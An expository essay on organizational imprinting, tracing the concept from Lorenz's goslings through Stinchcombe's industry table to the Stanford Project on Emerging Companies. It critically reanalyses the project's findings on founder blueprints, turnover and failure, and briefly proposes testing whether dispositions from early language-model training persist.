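# Organizational imprinting and the persistence of founding conditions

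## What organizational imprinting means

Organizational imprinting is the claim that an organization takes on features of the environment in which it was founded and keeps them after that environment is gone. China's state-owned enterprises are an example. Many of them formed their routines during short periods of change, such as the socialist reform of 1956. Factories then had to fulfil a plan and had no market to sell into, so they concentrated on production and gave sales and marketing a low priority. Their workers had permanent jobs, known as the "iron rice bowl". Market reform began in 1978, but the management scholar Christopher Marquis argues in *Theorizing Historical Processes* that the old priorities had become part of how managers thought and still influence these enterprises today.

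The general argument goes back to the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. In 1965 he wrote that organizations founded in the same period share its "social technology", meaning the ways of arranging people and work available at the time, and that the resemblance lasts. It is hard to show that founding conditions cause this persistence. Old organizations may keep the features of their founding period because those features still work, or because organizations without them have closed. A related question now is whether the tendencies that language models pick up in early training or early use persist in a comparable way and resist later correction.

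### From birds to firms

The term "imprinting" comes from the study of birds, but the behavior was observed before it had that name. Douglas Spalding, a British naturalist, described it in an 1873 essay that Popular Science Monthly (1902) reprinted. He found that chicks just able to walk follow any moving object and, when guided by sight alone, are as ready to follow a duck or a man as a hen. Chicks that he let follow him from the start trailed after him for miles when they were older. He also kept three chicks hooded until they were nearly four days old, and each fled from him when he took the hood off. He was sure they would have run towards him a day earlier. The sample was small, and Spalding admitted that he could only guess at what the result meant, but the experiment already contains the idea that the same stimulus has a different effect depending on when it arrives.

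(Marquis and András Tilcsik, whose 2013 review gave organization studies its standard definition of imprinting, attach Spalding's phrase "stamped in their nature" to the following of moving objects. In the essay the phrase belongs to something else, the way a chick that has never seen another chick still runs off with a morsel too big to swallow at once. That is inborn behaviour, which is exactly what imprinting is not.)

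The German ornithologist Oskar Heinroth encountered the same attachment when owls and ravens that he had raised by hand would not breed, because they courted their keepers and ignored each other. Heinroth (1910) also wrote at length about ducks and geese in *Beiträge zur Biologie, namentlich Ethologie und Psychologie der Anatiden*. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, took up Heinroth's observations in a 209-page paper of 1935 and called the process *Prägung*, the German for stamping or coining. He became known as its discoverer, although people had known of the phenomenon for centuries, as Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2024) point out in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour*. Lorenz (1937) proposed the English term "imprinting" in the abridged version of his paper, *The Companion in the Bird's World*.

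*Konrad Lorenz, 1903–1989*, a short notice in the American Journal of Psychiatry, describes Lorenz's best-known demonstration. A goose hatched half of her eggs, and the other half hatched in an incubator. The goslings she hatched followed her, while those from the incubator followed Lorenz. When he put all the goslings in a box together and then released them, they separated again, each going back to the goose or to Lorenz.

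Lorenz held that imprinting differs from ordinary learning in several ways. It happens only in a brief period, which in young partridges lasts a matter of hours. It can also settle a behaviour long before the behaviour appears. Lorenz had a pair of greylag geese hatch some Muscovy ducks, which left their foster-parents in the seventh week and then lived normally among Muscovies. When the one drake among them began to court ten months later, he courted geese. Lorenz also thought that imprinting, once it has happened, is "totally irreversible". His evidence was a gosling that he kept away from other geese for over a week, until it firmly followed people, and then gave to a turkey hen. For a fortnight it went about with the hen, but only when Lorenz was out of sight. Then it left her and waited at his front door for a person to come out, although it had followed him only three times in those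 two weeks, for about a minute each.

Of Lorenz's claims about imprinting, irreversibility has held up least well. Simply Psychology's *Konrad Lorenz* cites later experiments in which chicks that had spent time with their own species went on to mate normally, and a similar reversal in ducklings. Researchers now speak of a flexible "sensitive period" rather than a rigid "critical" one. Lorenz's own paper includes a partial exception, a male bittern in the Amsterdam zoo that acquired a new behaviour through later experience but kept his old preference. He courted people, but eventually accepted a female and raised several broods with her. Even then, whenever his old keeper appeared, he drove the female off the nest and invited the keeper to sit on the eggs.

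Lorenz believed that imprinting occurred only in birds, so he did not apply the idea to organizations. Stinchcombe introduced the idea to organization theory in his 1965 essay, but he never used the term. *Imprinting*, in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, incorrectly dates the term's entry into the field to that essay. Later scholars applied the biological label to his argument. They borrowed the pattern of early openness followed by persistence but not a mechanism, so findings about how imprinting works in a bird's brain are not evidence about organizations.

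### The definition

Marquis and Tilcsik's definition of imprinting has three parts. First, the entity goes through a sensitive period, in which it is much more open to outside influence than usual. Second, during that period it develops features that reflect prominent parts of its environment, such as a regulation, the state of the economy or an available technology. Third, it keeps those features, called imprints, after the environment has changed significantly. Under the theory, a new firm reflects only what is salient to the people building it, so two firms founded in the same year can carry different imprints.

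Marquis applies the same scheme to industries, networks and individual people as well as organizations. Marquis and Tilcsik also allow for sensitive periods after the founding, when a transition such as a merger, a first stock exchange listing or a move into a different main business unsettles an organization's arrangements. A company that goes public has to rebuild its accounts, board and reporting quickly, and it will probably build them in whatever way investors and regulators favour that year.

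Extending imprinting to periods after founding is sensible, since founding is not the only time when an organization is open to change. But it also makes the theory easier to abuse. If any upheaval can count as a sensitive period, a researcher who finds an odd persistent feature can search the company's history for an upheaval to explain it, and will usually find one. The claim is meaningful only when the researcher names the period in advance or shows independently that the organization was more open to change then than at other times.

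Persistence, too, has limits. Marquis and Tilcsik do not mean permanence: imprints can fade, and later ones can settle on top of earlier ones.

### Path dependence, cohorts and inertia

Writers often conflate imprinting with several other theories in which the present depends on the past. The closest is path dependence, in which positive feedback magnifies small or chance events and increasingly locks in their results. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout, so manufacturers built it, so more typists learned it, until switching to a better layout would have cost more than anyone was willing to pay. In Marquis's account, the initial condition matters greatly in imprinting but little in path dependence, where the outcome depends on the chain of events that follows. The effect of imprinting holds steady or declines over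 time, while that of path dependence gets stronger.

Imprinting and feedback among users can act in sequence on the same object, and the QWERTY keyboard may be an example. Early typewriters had metal arms that were slow to fall back, and according to historical work that Marquis cites, the inventors arranged the letters to keep the arms from colliding. If so, the layout reflects the technical limits of its day, which looks like an imprint, and feedback among users then kept it in place.

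Imprinting and path dependence also occur separately. VHS beat Sony's technically superior Betamax after Matsushita secured films for VHS through an agreement with the major Hollywood studios, and its lead then reinforced itself. This is path dependence without the imprint of a founding environment, and a deal struck at another time might have locked in Betamax instead. Marquis describes imprinting without path dependence among Chinese entrepreneurs who had absorbed the Communist Party's hostility to foreign capital before 1978. They went into business after the party had changed its line, but still tended to avoid foreign partners. No feedback strengthened their reluctance, and dealing with reform-minded officials gradually weakened it.

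A cohort effect, in the broad sense, is any similarity among entities founded at the same time, whatever produced it. (Marquis uses the term more narrowly, for a similarity that shared experience and collective memory build up over a lifetime.) Imprinting is one possible cause, but a cohort effect can arise without it. People of one generation may hold similar views about the roles of men and women, for instance, but research that Marquis cites attributes much of this similarity to what they learned together later on. Lorenz's goslings show that imprinting can also occur without making a cohort alike. They hatched together from one clutch, so they formed a single cohort, but half of them followed a goose and half followed a man.

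Structural inertia explains why an organization's features last, but not where they came from. It is an organization's resistance to changing its core features, together with the added risk of failure when it does change them. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who developed the idea in 1984, argued that customers, investors and employees favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability depends on doing things the same way each time, so the pressures that help an organization survive also make it hard to change. An organization that rebuilds its core loses some of its reliability and for a while faces some of the risks of a new firm.

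Institutionalization is the process by which people come to take a practice for granted and value it beyond its usefulness. The iron rice bowl, for example, began as an employment rule, but in time people could come to see it as part of what made an enterprise decent. Inertia and institutionalization can both preserve features of any age or origin, including ones an organization picked up by accident decades after its founding. Imprinting is a more specific claim because it ties a feature to a particular environment at a particular time. Stinchcombe expected features to persist partly because of tradition and vested interests.

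### What a test needs

An old firm with old habits is weak evidence of imprinting. A convincing test must first measure the founding condition itself, such as how much of the local economy was centrally planned. The founding year is a poor substitute because firms founded in the same year are also the same age in any single survey, so a difference between firms founded in 1956 and firms founded in 1986 might come from age alone. Preferably, the researcher would also compare firms of the same age that started under different conditions.

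That condition must also have changed since founding. If it hasn't, a firm that fits its founding environment also fits its present one, and no one can tell which of the two produced the feature. Imprinting predicts that, among organizations facing the same condition today, the condition at founding still helps to predict the feature. If the condition hasn't changed for any of them, they were all founded under the same condition, so there are no differences with which to test the prediction.

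Finally, the comparison has to rule out two rival explanations. The first is that the firm keeps the feature because it is still useful, regardless of its history. The second is selection. If half the factories of 1956 had opened with strong sales departments, and planners had closed all of those, the survivors would all be weak at selling. This would look like imprinting even if no factory had taken on anything from its surroundings. To exclude selection, researchers need records of the organizations that failed, or at least evidence that the feature didn't affect survival. Selection can also occur at founding, since certain kinds of founders may choose certain times and places to start.

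By this standard, the state-owned enterprises illustrate imprinting but are not yet evidence for it. The state still owns them, so part of the founding condition never went away. Their employees also have a present interest in defending permanent jobs, as Marquis notes. Researchers cannot assign founding conditions to firms the way Lorenz could divide a clutch of eggs, so they have had to look for cases where a law, a technology or a whole regime changed after firms were founded.

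Language models allow an experiment closer to dividing the eggs, because developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict general text, mostly from the web and books. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality data. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and preference optimization, which makes answers that human or automated judges prefer more likely and answers they reject less likely. After release, the developer may keep adjusting the model or replace it with a successor. A disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, might persist through all these changes. To test this, a developer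 can train two copies that differ only in an early stage, give both the same later training, and measure whether their dispositions still differ. A remaining difference would establish persistence. Establishing that pretraining is a sensitive period would also require showing that the same text has a weaker effect when introduced later.

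## Stinchcombe's industries: structure by era of origin

Stinchcombe's argument about founding conditions is part of his 1965 essay "Social Structure and Organizations", which examines how organizations and the society around them affect each other. The essay (reprinted as Stinchcombe, 2000) defines "social structure" as any stable characteristic of the society outside an organization, such as its laws, institutions or population. It defines an organization as a set of stable social relations that people create deliberately in order to pursue specific goals continuously. Armies and political parties qualify. A candidate's campaign committee does not, because it serves one short-run purpose, and neither does a family, because it serves many purposes at once. By that standard a family farm is only partly an organization, and farming is the extreme case in Stinchcombe's evidence.

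### Social technology

Stinchcombe uses urban construction as an example of an organizational form that needed the right social conditions to arise. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), the online edition of a part of the essay he reprinted in 1986, traces the industry's present form to European cities before the industrial revolution. Specialized craftsmen do the work, each subcontractor handles one craft, unions organize by craft, and the builder deals with the customer under a contract.

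All of this depended on conditions outside the building trade. A plasterer can live by plastering alone only where enough people live close together to keep him busy. Someone outside his family has to train him, and in those cities guild-like bodies of craftsmen did this. A customer will pay towards an unfinished house only if the law will enforce the contract. Workers also have to be free to change employers when their part of the job is done. Agrarian societies normally lacked these conditions, so a builder there could not have set up the same kind of firm, however well he understood the idea.

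New organizations depend on money as well as labour, law and skill. *Social Structure & Organizations*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the essay, includes among Stinchcombe's conditions the availability of elites who control the resources a new organization needs. The episode also stresses that the argument is not deterministic. Founders in the same period face different local contexts, and what they build depends on what they can obtain.

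The founding date is therefore a rough guide to the social technology that founders had. Walder (1978), in *Organizations, Social Structure, and Historical Change*, discusses an example from Immanuel Wallerstein's history of the European economy. In the sixteenth century, landlords east of the Elbe forced peasants who had been free back onto large estates to grow crops for the Baltic trade. In the same century, landlords in parts of western Europe cleared their estates, which created a class of landless workers. Although both regions were responding to the same economic crisis, an employer would have found it far easier to hire free labourers by the week in England than in the east.

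The sociologist Marc Schneiberg points out that later researchers cite Stinchcombe's essay for founding effects and the high failure rate of new organizations, although it begins with the earlier question of what gives people the incentive or capacity to create new forms at all. *Origins of Organizations*, a modern study of 591 entrepreneurs, provides evidence on that question. It treats founding as a series of activities, such as raising resources, registering the business and starting operations, and finds that social context has a fairly pervasive effect on them. This supports the first half of Stinchcombe's argument, that society shapes how organizations begin, but doesn't show whether founding characteristics last.

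### Three waves of fraternities

When an organizational form becomes possible, people whose purposes it suits tend to adopt it soon afterwards, so foundings come in bursts. One of Stinchcombe's examples is the American men's fraternity, a student club with its own rites and chapters at many colleges. Students started the national fraternities largely in three waves. The first came in the 1840s at northern colleges. The second came at southern colleges just after the Civil War and included Sigma Nu and Kappa Sigma, which both began in Virginia in 1869. The third ran from about 1900 to 1920, and its founders included Black and Jewish students whom the older fraternities generally excluded. Black students at Cornell started Alpha Phi Alpha in 1906.

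Fraternities make a cleaner comparison than industries in one respect, because technology can hardly account for differences between the waves. Every chapter needs a house, dues and new members, whichever wave it came from. But if a southern fraternity still recruits mostly in the South, its southern character may come from its current recruits as well as its origins. Foundings clearly cluster, and the clusters differ at the start. To show persistence, chapters that now recruit similar students on the same campus would have to still differ in ways that date from their founding.

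### The table of industries

Stinchcombe's main evidence that organizational forms persist is a table of American industries grouped by the period in which they arose. Farming, construction and retail trade predate the factory. Textiles represent the early factories of the nineteenth century, railroads the period after that, and industries such as motor vehicles and air transport the modern period. He used mid-twentieth-century census data to compare their workforces, including the share of self-employed people and unpaid family members in each industry and the share of clerical and professional staff in its administration.

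The measures correspond to steps in the history of management. Where many workers are unpaid relatives of the owner, the enterprise has not separated from the household. Where proprietors are numerous, owners still run their own firms. A large clerical staff suggests that managers run the firm through files and written reports, which they need when they cannot see the work directly. Professionals such as engineers and accountants bring expertise they acquired outside the firm.

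The later steps belong to what historians call the managerial revolution, in which salaried managers replaced owners in running large companies. American railroads were the first to face the problem of running a large company, because they had to coordinate many units over long distances. In the 1850s small railroads made profits while big ones lost money, and in 1855 Daniel McCallum, the general superintendent of the Erie Railroad, concluded that management was the cause. The solution was a hierarchy of salaried officials who sent written reports to their superiors. The historian Alfred Chandler attributed the American economy's success in the twentieth century to large enterprises of this kind. He considered them dramatically more efficient than the small family firms before them, as Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin recount in *Beyond Markets and Hierarchies*.

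In Stinchcombe's table, the makeup of an industry's workforce roughly corresponds to the industry's age. Farming, which began when the household was the ordinary unit of production, still relied heavily on farmers and their relatives. Industries that arose after the managerial revolution had few proprietors and almost no unpaid family labour, but many clerks and professionals. A car company's founders had no household enterprise to convert and could hire salaried managers and trained engineers from the start.

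A strength of the comparison is that all these industries operated in the same country in the same year, under the same national laws and with access to the same schools and banks. If the society of the day determined how people organized work, the industries should have been much more alike than they were. Something specific to each industry kept them different, and Stinchcombe proposed that it was the period in which the industry began.

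### Three reasons for persistence

Stinchcombe gave three reasons why a form might outlast the conditions of its founding. It may still be the most efficient form available, it may be protected by tradition, vested interests and ideology, or competition may be too weak to threaten organizations that keep it. He thought more than one reason could apply at once. In construction, he thought the craft form survived partly because it suited the problems of building and partly because of tradition and vested interests. The three reasons imply different outcomes when conditions change, which can help to tell them apart.

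If efficiency is the whole explanation, the form should disappear once something else does the job better, about as fast as firms can replace their equipment and retrain their people. A builder starting today in a country that never had guilds should also arrive at roughly the same arrangement. History would explain when the form first appeared but not why it still exists. Stinchcombe himself had given a reason to take this possibility seriously in a 1959 paper, where he argued that craft administration is rational in construction because the amount and mix of work vary too much to support a permanent bureaucracy. His best example of a form with deep historical roots is therefore also one that a sensible builder might choose without any history.

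Efficiency is also easy to claim after the fact. A researcher can infer that a form is efficient because it has survived, then use its efficiency to explain its survival. Walder objected to similar circular reasoning among sociologists who treat each social change as an adjustment that restores balance, then cite the change as evidence that societies tend towards balance. To avoid this, a researcher needs a separate measure of performance, such as the cost and completion time of similar buildings put up by firms that subcontract each trade and by firms that employ all the trades themselves.

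If tradition or vested interest protects the form, it should survive for a time even when a better one is available. It should end when the people who benefit from it lose power or when others stop believing in it. There should also be visible resistance to change, since people have to work to defend a form that its results no longer justify. Brown University's fraternities are an example of such a conflict. Encyclopedia Brunoniana describes how the university put all seventeen on social probation after a series of fights and accidents, and how President Wriston then urged them to give up their discriminatory clauses. Wriston left office in 1955, and in December 1961 the student government, the Cammarian Club, was still calling on the fraternities to remove all membership restrictions. Exclusion clearly outlasted much official disapproval, but it counts as an imprint only for fraternities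 that excluded people from the beginning.

Weak competition can preserve a form even if nobody defends it or cares about it. An inefficient arrangement can last because customers have nowhere else to go, or because the organization doesn't depend on sales. If this is why a form persists, it should last longest in the most sheltered parts of the industry and fade quickly when a new rival enters or a protective tariff ends. But weak competition cannot explain why an organization has one inefficient form and not another. It only allows habit and interest to have an effect, so I expect it to matter mostly in combination with them.

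Family farms may have survived because they are efficient, even though Chandler argued that managerial enterprises were much more efficient than family firms. Chandler was writing about the most important industries, and a form that made railroads efficient need not suit a farm. Farm work is seasonal and spread over a large area, which makes hired workers hard to supervise, while relatives who share in the harvest need less supervision.

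### Old forms in new firms

The table describes industries, but most firms last for much less time than their industry does. If one firm in ten closes each year and a new one takes its place, only about one in two hundred of the original firms is left after fifty years. New firms must therefore be adopting an old industry's original form too, because persistence inside individual firms cannot explain why the industry keeps it.

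New firms have good reasons to copy existing ones. They face a high risk of failure, which Stinchcombe called the "liability of newness," and Talking About Organizations explains that a new form of organization must also get people to understand it and work within it. A contractor who sets up in the usual way avoids much of this difficulty, because he probably learned the business in an existing firm and his carpenters already know what their job includes. When newcomers copy for these reasons, the industry as a whole stays the same. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) later developed a general theory of this, arguing that in highly structured fields, individual efforts to deal rationally with uncertainty often make organizations more alike.

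Suppliers and customers add to the pressure. Suppose a new building firm wants to employ every trade permanently and train its workers to do several jobs. The unions organize by craft, so no existing agreement covers the firm's mixed jobs. Training schemes produce electricians and plumbers, not general building workers. Customers used to inviting separate bids for each part of a job will find the firm's single price hard to compare. The firm might fail even if its idea is better, because its partners have arranged their work around the old form.

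A construction company founded in 1950 resembles the building firms of earlier centuries more than it resembles an airline founded the same year. The company still reflects its founding environment, but the most prominent part of that environment was an industry with an established form. Stinchcombe's rule that organizations founded in the same period look alike therefore applies best to the first firms in a new industry, and much less to those that enter later. The process also involves path dependence, as with the QWERTY keyboard, because each firm that copies the form gives suppliers another reason to cater to it.

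The pattern could also be a selection effect, if new firms try many kinds of arrangements and only the conventional firms survive. Registers of new businesses could distinguish selection from imitation, because under selection unconventional firms should appear in the registers and then fail, while under imitation hardly any should appear.

Imitation preserves an imprint only as long as the firms that others copy still have it. Uncertainty leads newcomers to imitate established firms, but it can also lead established firms to imitate a successful newcomer, and a new form then spreads quickly.

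### Past technology or present technology

The most serious weakness of the table is that industries from the same era tend to share similar technology today, as well as when they were founded. Farming is the oldest industry in the comparison, and a farming family can own the equipment and do most of the work. Car manufacturing is young and needs large plants and constant coordination. Either age or technology would predict the workforces that Stinchcombe found, and the table cannot separate their effects.

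Trucking suggests that present technology matters a great deal. The industry grew up in the twentieth century, long after the railroads had shown how to run transport with a managerial hierarchy, yet many American truckers own the vehicle they drive. A truck costs far less than a railroad, and one person can operate it. If period of origin alone determined structure, trucking would resemble the airlines, but it has a good deal in common with farming. One counterexample does not refute a rough correlation, but the two explanations lead to different expectations about trucking, and the technological one fits better.

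It is also hard to say when an industry began. People made cloth at home long before there were factories. Walder summarizes Neil Smelser's history of British cotton, in which the work of cottage weaving and spinning families moved into factories during the industrial revolution. The textile industry has kept its original form fairly well if we date it from the early factories, but it clearly lost that form when technology changed if we date it from the spinning wheel. Starting from the factories leaves out the largest change, and some of the persistence in the table may come from choices like this one.

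Finally, the table covers only one point in time. Suppose proprietors and their relatives make up 70 percent of the workers in one industry and 2 percent in another. The industries may have had those shares since they began, as Stinchcombe's argument implies, or they may have started with similar shares and diverged as their technologies developed. Only a series of censuses could distinguish these histories. The argument does not require the shares to stay fixed, since all industries might hire more clerks as paperwork grows, but the differences between older and younger industries should last even as each changes how it works.

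Later business history gives some reason to doubt that industries keep the structure of their founding era. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, described a broad move away from the companies Chandler had studied, in which managers controlled many successive stages of production. Firms increasingly specialized in fewer stages, and Langlois found that this affected the traditional managerial industries as much as the high-technology firms of the late twentieth century. If the managerial industries had been strongly bound to the form of their founding era, they should have changed more slowly than firms with no such past.

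That evidence is indirect. Langlois studied how many stages of production a company controls, whereas Stinchcombe counted proprietors, relatives, clerks and professionals. A car company can buy its parts from outside and still employ many accountants. Two groups can also change by the same amount and remain as far apart as before. Still, the core structure of a generation of industries proved less durable than a reader of the 1965 table might have expected, and the pressure to change came from conditions that old and new firms shared.

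## Silicon Valley start-ups and their founders' blueprints

Stinchcombe compared whole industries, so he could not separate the effect of an industry's origins from the effect of its current technology. Comparing firms in one region, one decade and one broad line of business removes much of that difficulty. James Baron and Michael Hannan set up such a comparison in 1994 with the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which covers young technology firms in Silicon Valley. The project led to about ten papers, according to the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007).

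The researchers asked each founder what blueprint, or model of how work and employment should be organized, they had started with. They also asked each company's current chief executive what blueprint it now followed, and they tracked the companies until June 2001. The project bears on two separate claims, that blueprints persist and that a blueprint leaves traces in a firm even after it has been replaced.

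### The sample

Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, began with 676 firms in computing, telecommunications, medical and biological technology, and semiconductors. All had at least ten employees. None was more than about ten years old, because the researchers doubted that founders could reliably recall anything earlier. They approached 250 of these firms, and the first papers cover the 100 that agreed to take part. Later recruitment brought the total to over 170.

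Students in Stanford's MBA and doctoral programmes usually spent an hour with the founder, 45 minutes with the chief executive and 90 minutes with the manager responsible for personnel. They also recorded when each firm had introduced practices such as written job descriptions or stock options.

The project has no data on the blueprints of start-ups that failed before reaching ten employees, because its lower size limit excluded them. Even among the original 100 firms it included, seven had closed or left the area within two years of the first interviews, and another 14 had merged with or been bought by other companies.

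### Five models from three answers

About two-thirds of the first founders could describe some kind of blueprint. One of the others objected that "models are a source of failure for start-ups" and that a company should succeed first and find its model afterwards. The researchers had no categories in advance, but when they read the transcripts they found that the answers differed along three dimensions.

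The first dimension of a founder's blueprint is attachment, or why employees would stay. Some founders wanted a family feeling, which the researchers call "love". One of these founders fondly remembered Bill Hewlett, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, cooking hamburgers at the company picnic. Others relied on interesting work, and a third group on money. The second dimension is coordination and control. Founders might rely on colleagues and the company's culture, the professional standards that employees brought with them, formal procedures, or their own direct supervision. The third dimension is selection. Founders hired for the skills needed for an immediate task, for long-term potential, or for fit with the people already there.

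These options allow 36 combinations, but *The Company They Keep* (Burton, 2001) places the answers of 57 percent of 154 founders in just five of them.

| Model | Attachment | Selection | Coordination and control | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 7.1% |
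| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 3.9% |

Suppose a founder called Ruth started a network equipment company in 1990 and is explaining how she planned it. She expected engineers to join because the problem was hard and unsolved. She also paid well, but nearly every founder mentions pay, so the researchers coding her answers look for the reason she puts first and record "work". She needed people who could write usable software by the spring, which counts as "skills". She never meant to check on anyone, because the team would soon notice if somebody fell behind, and that counts as peer control. Together, these three answers make hers an engineering blueprint.

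If she had planned to run the company through written procedures, the same answers on the other two dimensions would place her in the bureaucracy model. If she had wanted a family-like company, hired for fit and supervised everyone herself, she would match none of the five models. But she would differ from the commitment model by one answer and from the others by at least two, so she would count as a near-commitment founder in some of the papers. A founder who chose money, skills and formal procedures is one answer away from both bureaucracy and autocracy. The researchers put such cases in a residual group, the "nontypes".

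*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) explains that when founders would not rank their reasons, the coders defaulted to work, skills and peer control. Two researchers coded each interview separately and settled most of their disagreements with the same defaults. A founder with no clear model could therefore end up in the engineering group. This is a weakness because the project's 2006 paper on failure uses that group as the baseline for comparing the other founding models.

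The models partly reflect the settings founders came from. The star model resembles academic science, and 42 percent of the firms in medical technology or research started with it, compared with 2 percent of the other firms. Five-sixths of the firms in which the founder's family or friends were key partners started with the commitment model. These patterns fit the idea that founders build from what is salient to them. The differences among the firms also show that time and place only loosely determine which model a firm starts with, since all of them began in Silicon Valley within about a dozen years of each other.

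### What firms did with the blueprints

A founder's stated plan might not have affected how the firm was run. To check, *The Road Taken* tracked how quickly firms adopted 25 personnel practices and documents. The researchers estimated the rate at which firms without a given practice introduced it, allowing for industry, age and number of employees. They used four models, with a single "factory" model in place of the bureaucracy and autocracy models in later papers.

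The adoption rate differed by founding model for 18 of the 25 practices. The significance threshold was a lenient 10 percent, and each practice had three chances to meet it, but chance alone would produce no more than seven or eight such results. The differences also make sense. Commitment firms, which hoped to keep people for years, began background checks on applicants at about six times the rate of factory firms. Star firms introduced stock options at about three times the rate of factory firms, presumably to keep their scientists.

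The evidence on personnel managers is weaker. Firms with any of the other three models appointed their first full-time personnel manager at at least eight times the rate of factory firms. But founders with different employment models also tended to have different business strategies. When the researchers controlled for strategy, the estimates fell to between two and three times the factory rate and were no longer statistically significant. Baron and colleagues still describe the blueprint's effect as strong and independent, but their table doesn't support that description.

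These results show that founders acted on their blueprints, but not that the blueprints persisted in the sense that imprinting requires, because many of the founders were still in charge and conditions in Silicon Valley had not changed much since they started their firms.

### How many blueprints lasted

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest count, comparing the founder's blueprint with the current chief executive's in 156 firms. The firms had a median age of about six years, yet only 46 of the 86 that had started with one of the five models (53 percent) still had the same one.

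Chief executives still described the model their firm was founded on far more often than would be expected by chance. Six of the 13 firms founded on the star model later had a chief executive who described a star model, compared with one of the other 143. For the commitment model, the figures were seven of 11 and three of 145.

Part of the reason is that the chief executive was often the founder. *Labor Pains* reports that 64 percent of firms still led by a founder had kept the blueprint unchanged on all three dimensions, compared with 24 percent of firms led by someone else. When the founder is still in charge, the two descriptions can come from the same person in the same round of interviews, so it is no surprise that they agree. Firms with new leaders are a better test of whether an organization, rather than a person, keeps a blueprint, and about three-quarters of them had changed theirs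 in some respect.

The evidence on which models last longest is less certain than the papers suggest. In a 1996 companion paper to *The Road Taken*, the same researchers found that the star and commitment models were less stable than the engineering and factory models. In the 2006 figures, however, the commitment model survived in a larger share of firms (7 of 11) than the engineering model did (25 of 49).

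A change in the coding probably accounts for much of the difference. Under the 1996 rules, a founder who relied on interesting work and did not leave control to professional standards went into the engineering group, even if he or she planned formal procedures. Later papers call that combination bureaucracy. Twelve of the 49 engineering firms made this move from peer control to formal procedures. Under the 1996 rules they would have stayed in the engineering group, and its survival rate would rise from 51 to 76 percent, above the rates for star and commitment firms. With only 11 commitment firms and 13 star firms, one or two companies can also change the ranking.

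### Traces of a replaced blueprint

A firm can drop its founder's ideas and still carry their effects, for example in the number of managers it employs. Baron, Hannan and Burton examined this in a 1999 paper on how many managers and administrators young firms take on. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Building the iron cage*, describes it as arguing for strong path dependence. The researchers use that phrase too, but they mean that early conditions have lasting effects. They do not identify positive feedback of the kind that locked in the QWERTY keyboard, so "imprint" is the better word for what they found.

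They compared how well the founder's original blueprint and the current chief executive's blueprint predicted a firm's administrative staffing at the time of the interviews. Staffing was strongly related to the founder's blueprint but, as Hannan and colleagues recount, unrelated to the chief executive's. Of the project's results, this comes closest to evidence of imprinting.

The finding also eases the concern that founders, who were describing plans they had made years earlier, might have adjusted their accounts to fit the companies they ended up with. If people were fitting their descriptions to the present, the chief executives' answers should have matched present staffing at least as well as the founders' did.

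The project did not run long enough to show whether the founder's influence would still be visible after 20 years. Over six years, slow turnover of managers may be enough to explain the pattern. A recently appointed chief executive has had little time to hire or dismiss anyone, so the staffing will still reflect his predecessor.

Diane Burton and Christine Beckman studied imprinting in individual jobs. In 2007 they reported that the first person to hold a position in a young firm affects the turnover of later holders, an effect they call a position imprint. For example, if a company's first head of marketing is a former engineer who spends half her time on product design, her colleagues might come to expect that of the job. A successor with an ordinary marketing career may then find that it doesn't suit him, even though his last job had the same title. The first holder's continued presence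 can't explain the effect, because she has left by the time it is measured. In a firm that its founder still runs, the founder's presence might explain why a blueprint persists.

### Staff who leave after a change

If blueprints matter to employees, changing one should cause some of them to leave. *Labor Pains* tests this with 101 firms that supplied one to four years of annual turnover figures between 1991 and 1995. Average turnover was 13 percent a year. The researchers measured change as the number of dimensions, from zero to three, on which the chief executive's blueprint differed from the founder's.

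Turnover rose with each dimension that had changed. The analysis uses the square root of the turnover rate. In the simplest version, the predicted square root is 2.594 for a firm with no change, and each changed dimension adds 0.660. Baron and colleagues square the total addition, 1.98, and report that turnover is 3.9 percentage points higher in a firm that changed on all three dimensions. This figure is much too low, because each prediction has to be squared before subtracting one from the other. Doing so gives about 7 percent turnover in a stable firm and 21 percent in a fully changed one, a difference of 14 points.

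The effect remained after the researchers controlled for size, age, industry, venture capital and a change of chief executive. A new chief executive was associated with higher turnover, but most of that association disappeared once they controlled for the change of blueprint, so employees apparently accepted a new chief executive more easily than new terms of employment.

Long-serving staff seem to have left in the greatest numbers. For each dimension of the blueprint that a firm changed, the share of employees who had been there five years or more was almost five percentage points lower, and the share hired in the previous six months was five points higher. These comparisons allow for the firm's overall turnover. Baron and colleagues call the evidence exploratory because they had no records of which individuals had left, but it is what one would expect if the people who minded the change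 were those who had joined under the old blueprint.

The direction of change also mattered. Moves to bureaucracy or autocracy generally raised turnover, while a move from bureaucracy to engineering seems to have lowered it. Some of these comparisons, including the last, are highly statistically significant but rest on a single firm. The overall effect of change is much better supported than any ranking of particular changes.

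### The threefold rise in failure

The 2006 paper reports that changing the blueprint triples a start-up's risk of failure, a result often repeated in accounts of the project. Of the 154 firms it covers, 28 failed between being sampled and June 2001. A firm counted as failed if it disbanded, vanished without trace or was sold in what press reports and analysts treated as a defeat.

The researchers estimated the hazard of failure, the rate at which surviving firms fail in a given month. The hazard for firms that had changed only their blueprint was 3.3 times that for firms that had kept both their blueprint and their leadership. For firms that had changed their blueprint and appointed a chief executive from outside, it was 3.1 times as high. Appointing an outsider without changing the blueprint made no detectable difference.

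"Tripled" is a fair summary of the estimate, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 28 failures. The standard error for a change of blueprint alone implies a 95 percent interval from about 1.2 to 9 times the hazard for stable firms, so the true effect could be a modest increase or a very large one. The absolute risk also depends on the baseline. If stable firms fail at 2 percent a year, firms that change would fail at about 6 percent, and most would still survive the next few years.

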